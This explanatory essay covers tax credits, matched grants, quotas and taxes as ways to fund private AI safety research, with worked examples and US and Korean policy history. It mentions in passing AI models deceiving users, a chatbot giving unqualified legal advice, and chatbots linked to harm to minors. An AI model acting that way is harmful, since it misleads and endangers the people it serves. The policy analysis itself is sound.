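# Tax credits and matched subsidies for private AI safety research

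## Why governments subsidize private research, and what AI safety research is

Many governments pay part of the cost of private companies' research, through grants or through lower taxes for firms that do research. A government could use either tool to support AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to find out whether they do. Much of this work on the most capable models happens inside the companies that build them, so the case for public money depends on whether those companies would do too little safety research with their own money.

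### Why firms do too little research

A firm that pays the full cost of research rarely keeps all of the benefit. Competitors read its papers, copy its methods or hire its researchers. Economists use the term "spillovers" for benefits that go to people or firms that did not pay for the research. Because the firm weighs the cost only against its own gain, it turns down some projects that would be worth doing for society as a whole.

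Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The method would save the developer $6 million in repairs and lost sales, save rivals that copied it $5 million, and prevent $9 million in harm to the public. The total benefit is twice the cost, but the developer won't fund the work because it would lose $4 million. A public contribution of a little over $4 million would make the project profitable for the developer.

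The $5 million benefit that goes to rivals is the usual reason for subsidizing research of any kind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether compulsory insurance could restrain AI developers, applies this reasoning to safety. Exploratory safety research produces knowledge, which spreads to competitors more easily than machinery does, and its costs come early and stay the same even if few people use the result. Public grants exist largely to address these two problems. The paper leaves open how much of the needed safety work is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements, for which the case for grants is weaker. As an alternative to subsidies, it suggests legally requiring developers to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would in effect make them share the cost of safety research.

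The $9 million that goes to the public may make the gap wider for safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone create non-consensual intimate images. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm and may have no dealings with the developer. Firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, slow to appear or hard to trace. The previous edition (2025) likens such harms to pollution and tobacco, where the producer can also leave society to bear much of the cost.

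Competition may add to the problem, because a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk can lose ground to one that puts speed first. Industry insiders told Mills that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). But the evidence that firms underinvest in safety is weaker than people's confidence in the claim suggests. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and findings from other industries.

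Theory has since become more specific. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each business over the fee, each business decides how much further safety training to add, and finally the businesses compete for customers. Each unit that a business sells costs it

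c = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ.

Here a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents add to that cost when training falls short. N, the effective amount of safety data, combines the business's own data, k, with the supplier's, n. The exponent ρ discounts the supplier's data because they fit the business's task less closely, and the exponent β sets how quickly more data reduce accidents.

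Tsoy finds that the competing businesses that deploy a model generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's total profits. Safety spending lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from rivals, but this shift in sales doesn't benefit the industry as a whole. The model developer may spend too little, because its safety training makes every customer's product cheaper to run but customers keep part of that gain through bargaining. By this account, there is more reason to subsidize the developer than the businesses that deploy its model.

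Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more data can fix, and Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside. The model includes only the accident costs that businesses bear themselves, through lost reputation or penalties. Harm that no firm pays for would add to the shortfall that Tsoy derives.

### Why firms pay for safety work anyway

Even without a subsidy, firms have a reason to do some safety work, because an unreliable model is a bad product. Tsoy's example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about canceling a booking. The agency has a commercial reason to prevent that, or to pay its supplier to do so.

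Scandals and lawsuits provide further reasons. In October 2025 Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, check users' ages and set up a nonprofit safety lab. *Regulation and AI Governance* (2026) notes that TechCrunch linked the decision to the deaths of at least two teenagers. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, protects minors who use such chatbots and allows private lawsuits for $1,000 per violation. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

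Regulation also creates work that firms must pay for. Several recent state laws require AI companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported those laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

A company's charter can also matter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. It is hard to tell how much this duty affects spending. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that the company plays down its willingness to bear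 real costs for safety and will not slow development on its own.

These motives are strongest when a customer can see the failure or a victim can sue over it, and weak when the harm is remote or no one can trace it to a particular developer. A subsidy for making chatbots more polite would therefore go mostly to work that firms already have good reason to do.

### Alignment, interpretability and evaluation

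Most AI safety research falls under three headings, and the costs differ a good deal among them.

Alignment research tries to make a system pursue what its developers or users want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Tsoy says such training can improve traits such as avoiding toxic language and refusing to help with misconduct. The developer pays for engineers, people to judge the answers, and computing power, and Tsoy assumes that the total cost rises in proportion to the amount of training data. The same training also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful enough to sell, so eligible work is hard to define in law.

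Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its output. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a second, simpler network on the internal activity of one of the company's Claude models to separate that activity into millions of patterns. One pattern became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When the researchers artificially strengthened that pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the pattern influenced the model's behavior. This work requires specialist researchers, access to the model's internals and substantial computing power to record and analyze the activity.

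Evaluation research measures what a system can do and how it behaves. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, an ability that could speed up AI development. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, access to specialized chips and thousands of dollars of computing power. The researchers who had written the papers then judged whether the agents' work was good enough to publish. Such a test takes expert time as well as computing power, and two papers are a small sample for the expense. Developers also incur costs when they give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organizations in the company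 and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a fixed stock of computing power among safety research, customers and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Any extra computing power for safety has to come from the other two uses, so a developer that is short of chips gives up sales or progress, as well as money, when it expands its safety work.

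### What developers spend on safety

In September 2026, Anthropic released internal measurements showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during one week in July went to safety research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives that figure and a second one of about 12%, which counts only research and development that AI systems did themselves.

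Anthropic describes these shares as conservative because they leave out work that serves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. The company adds that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the share is a poor measure of how many people work on it or what they cost. All three points are reasonable, but they come from the company that did the counting, and the count covered only one week.

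Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If all of that expense had gone to research and development, and if the July share had held throughout, safety research on the narrow definition would have used about $540 million. The true figure on that definition is probably well below this, because much of the computing power serves customers.

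Other evidence is less precise. In an opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) used a rough estimate of staffing and called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with the money that goes into more powerful systems. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) instead measures safety's share of what the companies publish. It tests a ranking widely believed among safety researchers, with Anthropic at the top, Google DeepMind and OpenAI below it, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom. It cautions that publication counts may have little to do with how much a company invests in safety, because a company can publish many cheap papers or keep its most expensive work secret.

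No audited total of safety spending exists for any developer or for the industry. One reason is that company accounts do not sort costs by purpose. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on the industry, divides the spending of Anthropic and of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. It does not list safety separately, and for Anthropic it could not even separate out staff costs. Developers also do not share a method of counting or submit to an independent check, as Anthropic acknowledges when it calls its own measurements a prototype.

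The easiest place to start measuring safety research would be computing power, which Anthropic calls one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every computing job, with the chip time it used and details such as the user and the model, and then separate capability work from the rest. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to evade the rules. That error is tolerable for capability research, which takes up 66% of a company's computing power in their illustration, but it could be larger than the total for a category as small as safety research. The logs would also leave out salaries,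 which a tax authority would need to know about.

### Deductions, credits and matched grants

Consider a firm that spends $10 million on safety research in a year, under a 21% tax on profits, the US federal rate.

A deduction reduces taxable income. If the firm deducts the $10 million at a 21% tax rate, it saves $2.1 million. Firms can also deduct ordinary business expenses, so a deduction does not favor research over advertising. A tax credit reduces the tax bill directly, so a 20% credit on the same spending is worth $2 million.

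The firm can use that credit in full only if it owes enough tax. If its tax bill is $500,000, an ordinary credit cancels the bill, and the firm can carry the remaining $1.5 million forward to a more profitable year if the law allows. With a refundable credit, the government pays the $1.5 million in cash. The difference matters for young AI companies, which can have large losses. Epoch AI cites a projection from December 2025 in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. A firm with losses that large would normally owe little or no tax on profits.

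With a matched subsidy, the government pays a share of a project's cost on condition that the firm or another funder pays the rest. The subsidy is separate from the firm's tax bill. With a one-for-one match, the firm puts in $5 million, the government adds $5 million, and the same $10 million project goes ahead.

Credits also differ in how much spending they cover. A volume-based credit applies to all of a firm's research spending, while an incremental credit applies only to spending above a base amount. If the firm spends $10 million and the base is $8 million, a 20% incremental credit applies to $2 million and costs the government $400,000, while a 20% volume-based credit costs $2 million. Under either credit, the firm gets 20 cents for spending one more dollar. The user cost of research is economists' term for what that additional dollar costs the firm after taxes and subsidies. In this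 example, it is 79 cents with the deduction alone and 59 cents with either credit added, provided that the law lets the firm claim both the deduction and the credit in full.

### What the public money buys

The usual test of a research subsidy is its additionality, meaning the research that happens because of the subsidy and would not have happened without it. As a ratio:

additionality ratio = extra research spending ÷ subsidy paid

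Suppose the firm would have spent $8 million without a subsidy and spends $10 million with one, so the subsidy adds $2 million of research. Under the volume-based credit, the ratio is 1, because the government also paid $2 million. Under the incremental credit, the ratio is 5, because the government paid only $400,000. A subsidy with a ratio below 1 can still be worthwhile, because the benefits to outsiders may make up the difference. The research may also be poor even when the ratio is high.

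Even with a ratio of 1, most of the volume-based credit in this example is windfall, or subsidy for research that the firm would have done anyway. The $1.6 million credit on the first $8 million of spending led to no additional research. The research that $8 million funded was real, though, and the firm broke no rule by claiming the credit.

Relabeling means that a firm reports other spending as eligible research. Suppose $1 million of the $10 million was routine product testing that the firm had always done and now reports as safety research. The firm's claim implies a ratio of 1, but the true ratio is 0.5, because real research rose by only $1 million while the government still paid $2 million.

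An auditor with access to project records may be able to catch relabeling if the law defines clearly enough what counts. Records can't reveal windfall in the same way, because no document shows what a firm would have spent without the subsidy. Economists have to estimate it, usually by comparing firms that received the subsidy with similar firms that did not. This would be harder for AI safety research because no developer has yet published an audited figure like the $8 million in the example. A government that wanted to pay only for increases in spending would first have to obtain that figure.

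## Proposals to subsidize AI safety research through the tax system

No government appears to have enacted a tax credit specifically for AI safety research. The two most detailed proposals are American and date from 2025, one by two law professors and the other by an advocacy group. Other writers propose favoring safety research within existing tax breaks, taxing AI companies and spending some of the revenue on safety, or requiring developers to devote a fixed share of their research to it.

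### New credits for safety research

Mirit Eyal-Cohen (who also publishes as Mirit Eyal) and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, proposed a tax credit for AI safety research. They circulated the proposal as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) and published a later version as *Racing to Safety* (2026). They estimate that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, and they attribute the gap to the public bearing the worst risks. A credit would make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They see this as its main advantage because American politicians resist any rule that might slow US companies in a race with China.

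The proposed credit is modeled on the orphan drug credit, which subsidizes research on treatments for rare diseases. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, lists the spending that would qualify: alignment research, interpretability, tests of whether a system withstands malicious attack, and staff training in secure design. Neither that review nor Arbel's later essay, *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), gives a rate for the research credit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which already evaluates ordinary research claims, would judge claims for the new credit. It would require detailed safety records and use industry benchmarks as they emerge.

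The professors would also give people and businesses a credit for buying AI systems that meet safety standards, such as those of the US standards agency NIST, much as buyers of efficient appliances have received credits. Arbel gives the example of a 10% credit on each token, the unit of text by which companies bill for AI use. Foreign developers would also have a reason to meet the standards, so that their American customers could get the discount. But a customer credit requires a test that can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, whereas a research credit requires only proof of how the money was spent. Arbel accepts that a full set of criteria may not exist yet and would start with common-sense requirements, then update them once or twice a year.

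The plan would also impose tax surcharges on companies for preventable safety risks and make them return earlier tax benefits if their systems later failed badly. This money would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks, so the credit itself would presumably come out of general revenue.

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more specific, though only two pages long. It sets the credit at 25% and ends it after ten years unless Congress renews it. The Treasury and the IRS would administer the credit and could consult NIST and other agencies on definitions. To claim it, a developer would have to spend more on qualifying work than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions where security requires them) and maintain a public policy on how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. The proposal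 does not identify a source of funding.

Eight kinds of research would qualify: governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. This list is much broader than alignment, interpretability and evaluation. Under human-AI collaboration, a company might claim for studying how office workers use its assistant, which it already has strong commercial reasons to do.

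In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Matrix treats 25% of that spending, or $10 million, as tax-exempt income, which at the 21% federal rate saves it $2.1 million, about 5% of what it spent. An ordinary 25% credit would instead reduce its tax bill by the full $10 million. Any bill based on the proposal would have to specify which of the two methods applies. For developers that lose money, Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting them transfer it to another company.

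The example also applies the 25% to the whole $40 million, although the company qualifies only by exceeding the previous year's spending. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, an incremental credit would pay 25% of the extra $1 million, or $250,000. In the example, the extra $1 million would instead earn a credit on the full $40 million, worth $10 million if it is subtracted directly from the tax bill. A company just short of the threshold would have a strong incentive to cross it. A company whose research budget was growing quickly would collect the full credit for an increase it had already planned. One that needed to double its safety spending would do better to spread the increase over several years, since each year's total becomes the next year's threshold.

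In March 2025 the group began pressing Republicans to put the credit into that year's budget package, as Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The resulting law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, contained no credit for AI safety, but it did help research in general. It let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately again and canceled a scheduled change that would have cut the value of the existing research credit for some multinationals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy*.

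Members of Congress have proposed AI-related tax credits for purposes other than safety research. MeriTalk reported on a bill that would cover 30% of the cost of training employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per worker a year. Another bill, listed in the American Action Forum's table of AI bills, includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, showed only one enacted law as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

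In *Tax credits would show Starmer is serious on AI*, Fessahaye (2025) called for a 30% credit for AI firms in general in Britain. The country's main research relief gives companies in any field a 20% credit, according to the OECD's entry on the UK's merged R&D relief (2026).

### Favoring safety within existing tax breaks

A government that already subsidizes research could give safety work better terms. The 2025 draft from Alabama included this option, with faster deductions for testing and alignment than for research that only makes systems more capable. Faster deductions would add little under current US law, because a company that can already deduct all its domestic research costs in the first year cannot deduct safety costs any sooner.

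The forum post *Tax incentives for AI safety* sketches an extra deduction worth 50% of safety costs, such as researchers' salaries, which would let a company deduct more than it spent. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction would save a profitable company 10.5 cents per dollar of salary, but a loss-making company would save nothing that year. The post concludes that the idea's promise is doubtful because the problems identified so far outnumber the benefits.

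AI companies have also asked for changes to the existing US research credit, but not to support safety research. OpenAI wants to modernize the credit's rule on computing costs. Leahey supports the change in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, but cautions that research policy need not become "an AI subsidy machine."

South Korea favors AI research more than most countries do. In February 2025 its National Assembly upgraded AI to a "national strategic technology," according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Tax Law to Boost Private AI Investment Passes National Assembly*. Semiconductors, batteries and vaccines have the same status. Large and medium-sized companies get a credit of 30–40% on research in these fields and small ones get 40–50%, ten percentage points more than in AI's previous category, according to Asia Business Daily's *Expanded AI Tax Benefits*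 (2025). A later rule change from the Ministry of Economy and Finance, *조세특례제한법 시행규칙 일부개정령안*, added AI data centers to the facilities that earn a higher investment credit. A decree of February 2026 added the cost of certain AI data to the research credit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Gazettes Presidential Decree* (2026).

The government's July 2025 tax plan divided AI into five subfields: generative AI, agents, advanced learning and inference, low-power computing, and "human-centered AI." The last covers technology that helps people understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, so some interpretability research might qualify. But the same rates apply to all five subfields. A large company that gets 40% back pays 60 cents per dollar of research, whether it is studying interpretability or building a more powerful model. The credit therefore gives the company no reason to move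 money from one to the other.

### Taxing AI companies and penalizing harm

Some writers prefer taxing AI companies to subsidizing them. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests that governments could earmark the revenue from an AI tax for related causes, including safety research, as the US earmarks gasoline tax revenue for highways. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make the public a part-owner of the largest AI companies, based on an equity tax described in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*.

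Earmarking pays for research elsewhere but doesn't reduce a company's tax bill for doing its own safety research, as a rebate would. Suppose a developer owes $20 million in AI tax and gets back 25 cents for each dollar it spends on safety research. If it spends $40 million, its bill falls to $10 million. Each extra dollar of research costs the developer the same as under a 25% credit, but the AI industry funds the subsidy instead of taxpayers in general. The incentive ends at $80 million of research, when the rebate cancels the entire tax, unless the government pays any excess in cash.

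Any such plan would first have to overcome opposition to the tax. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues against a tax on computing power because policymakers should help workers adapt to AI, not try to slow it down. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, written for the Tax Foundation, warns against designing tax policy for "outlandish" AI scenarios. That warning is about special taxes on AI, but it would apply equally to a safety credit justified mainly by the risk of catastrophe.

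*Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (Avi-Yonah, 2025) instead proposes penalizing harm by taxing each AI program separately from the company that owns it. To push companies to place each program in its own subsidiary, the law would make the parent fully liable for any harm if it did not. Experts would score the program on indices of harm, such as how often it makes false statements or how much copyrighted material went into its training. Programs with worse scores would owe more income tax, which would be collected by the countries where their users live. Ideally, the tax would eventually raise no revenue because the harm would have stopped.

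The proposal would reward any work that lowered the scores, without anyone having to decide what counts as safety research. But it would not encourage such research on a program that makes no profit, because there would be no income to tax. The indices can also count only harms that someone already knows how to measure, so they give companies little reason to study failures that haven't happened yet. Avi-Yonah accepts a version of this limit and confines the proposal to existing systems, excluding any future AI with human-level general intelligence.

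According to Narotzki, the Alabama proposal acknowledges that companies could avoid its surcharges by moving to countries with looser rules unless governments coordinate. Taking back past credits after a serious failure may also discourage companies from disclosing what went wrong, because they could lose several years of tax benefits.

### Requiring a fixed share of research

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The one-third target was voluntary, but a government could make it a legal quota.

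A quota fixes the share of research and leaves the cost uncertain, while a credit fixes the discount and leaves the amount of research uncertain. Take a developer that spends $100 million a year on research, $6 million of it on safety. The developer could meet a one-third quota in several ways:

- keep its total budget the same and move about $27 million from capability research to safety;
- leave capability research alone and raise safety spending from $6 million to $47 million;
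- leave safety spending at $6 million and cut capability research from $94 million to $12 million.

The last option would satisfy the rule without any new safety research, although people who want AI development to slow down might welcome it.

With a 25% credit, an extra dollar of safety research would cost the same developer 54 cents after tax instead of 79. To reach one-third of the original $100 million, its safety spending would have to rise more than fivefold, which is a lot to expect from a price cut of about a third. A quota could require that much spending at almost no cost to the Treasury, but it would also give companies a stronger motive to cheat. A company that passed off a dollar of capability research as safety work would gain 25 cents under the credit, while under a binding quota it would avoid spending a full dollar on real safety research.

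Gan describes a later version of the quota from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It would set minimum shares of computing power for safety research and for customers. Because the customers' share is protected, extra computing power for safety would tend to come out of capability research. A tax credit lets the developer choose where that computing power comes from. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research is more attractive than taking it from customers when capability research already uses a large share of computing power, or when its pace depends little on how much it gets.

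Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level would lead both AI developers and the businesses that deploy their models to invest more in safety. A strict minimum would also cut their profits, and might slow adoption or drive developers out of the market. A tax credit avoids that problem by having taxpayers cover part of the cost.

Voluntary pledges to devote a share of resources to safety have a poor record. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The team got only 1–2%, according to Arbel, and the company disbanded it within a year.

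### Should taxpayers pay?

OpenAI broke its promise despite having plenty of capital, so supporters of a credit have to explain why the public should pay the company to do what it had already said it would do. More generally, a credit would give public money to some of the world's richest companies for making sure their own products are safe, which many people would say is already their duty.

Bengio and colleagues favor public incentives such as prizes and don't make this objection themselves, but their view of what developers owe the public lends it support. They want developers to have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, and to be liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. A company under those obligations would have to pay for a good deal of safety research to stay in business.

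Arbel replies that the credit addresses "an allocation problem," not a shortage of money. Drug companies were also rich when Congress created the orphan drug credit, which was meant to influence where they spent their next dollar. A safety credit would similarly influence a research director's decision about which team should get the next group of engineers or cluster of chips.

That answers the objection that the companies can afford the research, but not the objection that they owe it. Liability or a quota would also influence the research director, at the company's expense. Arbel argues against relying on them partly because Congress has shown little interest in mandates, and partly because nobody yet knows enough about making AI safe to write good ones. The second reason is stronger because it would still hold if the politics changed. It also suggests that a credit is easiest to defend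 when it funds the discovery of methods that competitors can use for free. A developer plainly ought to test its own model before selling it, but it has no such obvious duty to make discoveries for its competitors. For that kind of work, the requirement to publish, which Americans for Responsible Innovation included, matters more than the rate of the credit.

The credit's small size is another reason for doubt. Even if Anthropic spent $540 million on safety computing in the first half of 2026, which is a generous estimate, a 25% credit would have been worth $135 million, less than 1% of its revenue in that period. The credit might still sway a decision between two teams, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the fear of falling behind a rival.

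Windfall is a risk even in the program that the Alabama proposal takes as its model. Eyal's CV (2026) lists a paper in progress called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall." Arbel nonetheless presents safety incentives as cheap measures with little downside. Jensen (2023) warns in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that subsidizing a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often do harm.

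Tax officials may also struggle to tell real safety research from "safety-washing," or work that mainly improves a company's image. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel admit that the field lacks accepted measures and that tax authorities may need outside experts. They propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would let capability research keep its advantage.

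Arbel thinks the most serious objection to the credit is that safety is hard to separate from capability. Many safety benchmarks improve as models become more powerful, even if no one has worked on safety. Arbel proposes attestation and audits as a remedy, and adds that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into it would make no economic sense, especially given the risk to their reputations. But a company could divert the subsidy without an elaborate scheme by reporting capability research it had already planned as safety work.

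## The US research credit: paying for increases in spending

American AI developers can already claim a tax credit for research, and some of their safety work probably qualifies. Congress created the credit in 1981, after private research had shrunk for a decade as a share of the economy. To avoid paying for research that firms would have done anyway, Congress applied the credit only to spending above a base amount. It has since changed how that amount is set several times.

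### Three ways to set the base

The original credit paid 25% of a firm's qualified research spending above a base. The base was the firm's average spending over the previous three years, or half of its current spending if that was higher (Rao 2016, *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*). For example, a firm that had spent $8 million, $9 million and $10 million had a base of $9 million. If it then spent $12 million, it received 25% of $3 million, or $750,000.

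The $12 million then became part of the average for the next three years. Every extra dollar of research raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of those years, which reduced the firm's later credits.

Congress cut the rate to 20% in 1986, and in 1989 it replaced the moving average with a fixed base. A firm calculated its base by multiplying its ratio of research to sales in 1984–1988 by its average sales over the previous four years. Firms without enough history used a ratio of 3%. Spending more on research this year no longer raised next year's base, but Congress kept the rule that the base could not fall below half of current spending.

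The fixed base suited fewer firms over time. Some could not document their 1980s spending, and others had such high ratios that they earned little credit. Congress responded with the alternative simplified credit, which firms could choose for tax years ending after 2006, according to PocketLaw's *Credit for increasing research activities*. The simplified credit is 14% of research spending above half the firm's average for the previous three years. The U.S. Treasury lists both methods, and a firm claims under one or the other.

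The credit was also temporary for most of its history. Congress extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit*. When the credit lapsed, Congress usually renewed it retroactively, but research done between July 1995 and June 1996 never qualified.

### What an extra dollar earns

Suppose a firm spends one more dollar on research this year and goes back to its old plan next year. Assume that it exceeds its base every year, without spending more than twice the base under the older rules. It owes enough tax to use each credit at once, expects the law to stay the same, and discounts future money at 10% a year. Other tax effects are left out. The extra dollar then earns

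net credit = r − (r × s ÷ 3) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³),

where r is the credit rate and s is the share of the three-year average that counts as the base. The sum in the last brackets is about 2.49. Under the 1981 rule s is 1, under the simplified credit it is 0.5, and under the fixed base it is zero because past research doesn't affect the base.

| Rule | Credit now | Credit lost in each of the next three years | Present value of the loss | Net credit |
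|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 moving average, 25% | 25 cents | 8.3 cents | 20.7 cents | 4.3 cents |
| Fixed base, 20% | 20 cents | 0 | 0 | 20 cents |
| Simplified credit, 14% | 14 cents | 2.3 cents | 5.8 cents | 8.2 cents |

So the 1981 credit's effective rate for this firm was about a sixth of the official 25%. Real firms had an even lower rate on average, because many spent less than their base or owed too little tax to use the full credit. The economist Rosanne Altshuler calculated that effective rates in 1981–1984 averaged less than a tenth of the official rate.

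A firm spending less than its base could end up with less credit overall by doing more research, because an extra dollar earned no credit that year but still raised the base for later years. Rao examined the 1981 tax returns of 68 companies and found that 46% were in this position.

A safety credit would have a similar problem if it paid 25% of the increase over the previous year's spending, which is one way to read the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation. A developer that spent an extra dollar this year would get 25 cents more credit this year and 25 cents less next year. At a 10% discount rate, it would gain 2.3 cents.

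The simplified credit gives firms a stronger incentive than the 1981 version did because only half of past spending counts toward the base. But it also gives windfalls to firms that don't increase their research. A firm that spends a steady $10 million a year receives 14% of $5 million, or $700,000, every year, whereas the 1981 rule would have paid it nothing. A volume-based credit would pay it for the other $5 million as well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2009 that the simplified credit gave some firms windfalls while weakening the incentive for new research.

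Fast-growing AI developers can in effect receive a 10% credit on all their qualified research spending, with no penalty in later years. Under the regular method, the research-to-sales ratio used to set a firm's base is capped at 16%. If a firm's qualified research exceeds 32% of its average sales over the past four years, its base is therefore the minimum, which is half of its current research spending. The firm receives 20% of the other half.

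If a developer spent $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion on qualified research in the last three years and spends $8 billion this year, the regular method would pay it $800 million. The simplified credit would pay $957 million, because its base is half the average of the previous three years, which is much lower than this year's spending. The developer would probably choose the simplified credit, which would cost taxpayers more but give the developer less reason to expand, since an extra dollar of research earns 8.2 cents under it and 10 cents under the regular method.

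### How much research the credit produced

Economists usually measure the effect of a research credit as an elasticity, the percentage change in research when its user cost changes by 1%. Studies from the mid-1980s suggested that the US credit did little, but Bronwyn Hall's 1993 study found a larger effect. Hall used companies' published accounts to track how each firm's research changed with its user cost. A 1% fall in the cost raised research by about 1.5% in the short run and 2.7% in the long run.

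An incremental credit depends on the firm's own spending, so it is hard to be sure that the credit caused a change in spending and not the reverse. A firm that expands its laboratory for an unrelated reason may rise above its base and start earning the credit. If it expands further, it may pass twice its base, which halves the rate on its last dollar. Hall dealt with this by using earlier values of the user cost to predict the current one. Another weakness was that the accounts included foreign research and product testing that could not earn the credit.

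Rao used confidential tax returns from 1981–1991 and relied on changes in the law to separate cause from effect. For each firm, Rao took research spending from two years earlier and calculated what the credit would be worth under the current year's rules and under the previous year's. The spending was the same in both calculations, so any difference came from the law. Rao then tested whether research grew faster at firms that gained more from the new rules. This method works only in years when the rules changed, so the main estimate uses data from 1986–1990.

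According to that estimate, a 10% cut in the user cost led the average firm to raise its ratio of research to sales by 19.8%. Each dollar of lost tax revenue produced about $1.80 of new research, an additionality ratio of 1.8. The result held up when Rao controlled for industry and for firms' past spending. Among firms that reported research every year, the increase in research relative to sales was only about 12%, and its margin of error included zero.

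Other research points to smaller effects. Hall and Van Reenen reviewed the evidence, which they admitted was imperfect, and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of research. A later comparison of countries by Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found that a 10% cut in the user cost raised research by 1.4% at first and by about 11% eventually. Daniel Wilson's comparison of US states found a long-run increase of about 7%, nearly all offset by losses in other states.

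These differences matter a good deal for a safety credit. If a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research, a credit that cuts the cost by 10% would raise its spending to about $120 million under Rao's estimate and about $101 million under the short-run figure from the comparison of countries.

Neither figure comes from firms much like OpenAI or Anthropic. The average firm in Rao's data spent nearly $9 million a year on qualified research, and the top 1% of firms did 71% of the research in the sample. Because the estimate describes the average firm, it could be accurate for most companies but not for the few that do most of the research. When Rao divided firms by their assets, large firms raised their spending less than small ones at first but kept the increase, while small firms later reversed part of theirs. Firms less than ten years old reversed nearly all of it. Firms that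 owed no tax responded strongly at first, but neither they nor multinationals showed a clear long-run effect.

Anthropic is large and only five years old, and it has a history of losses. Each of these facts suggests a different prediction, and the published results include no estimate for firms with all three characteristics.

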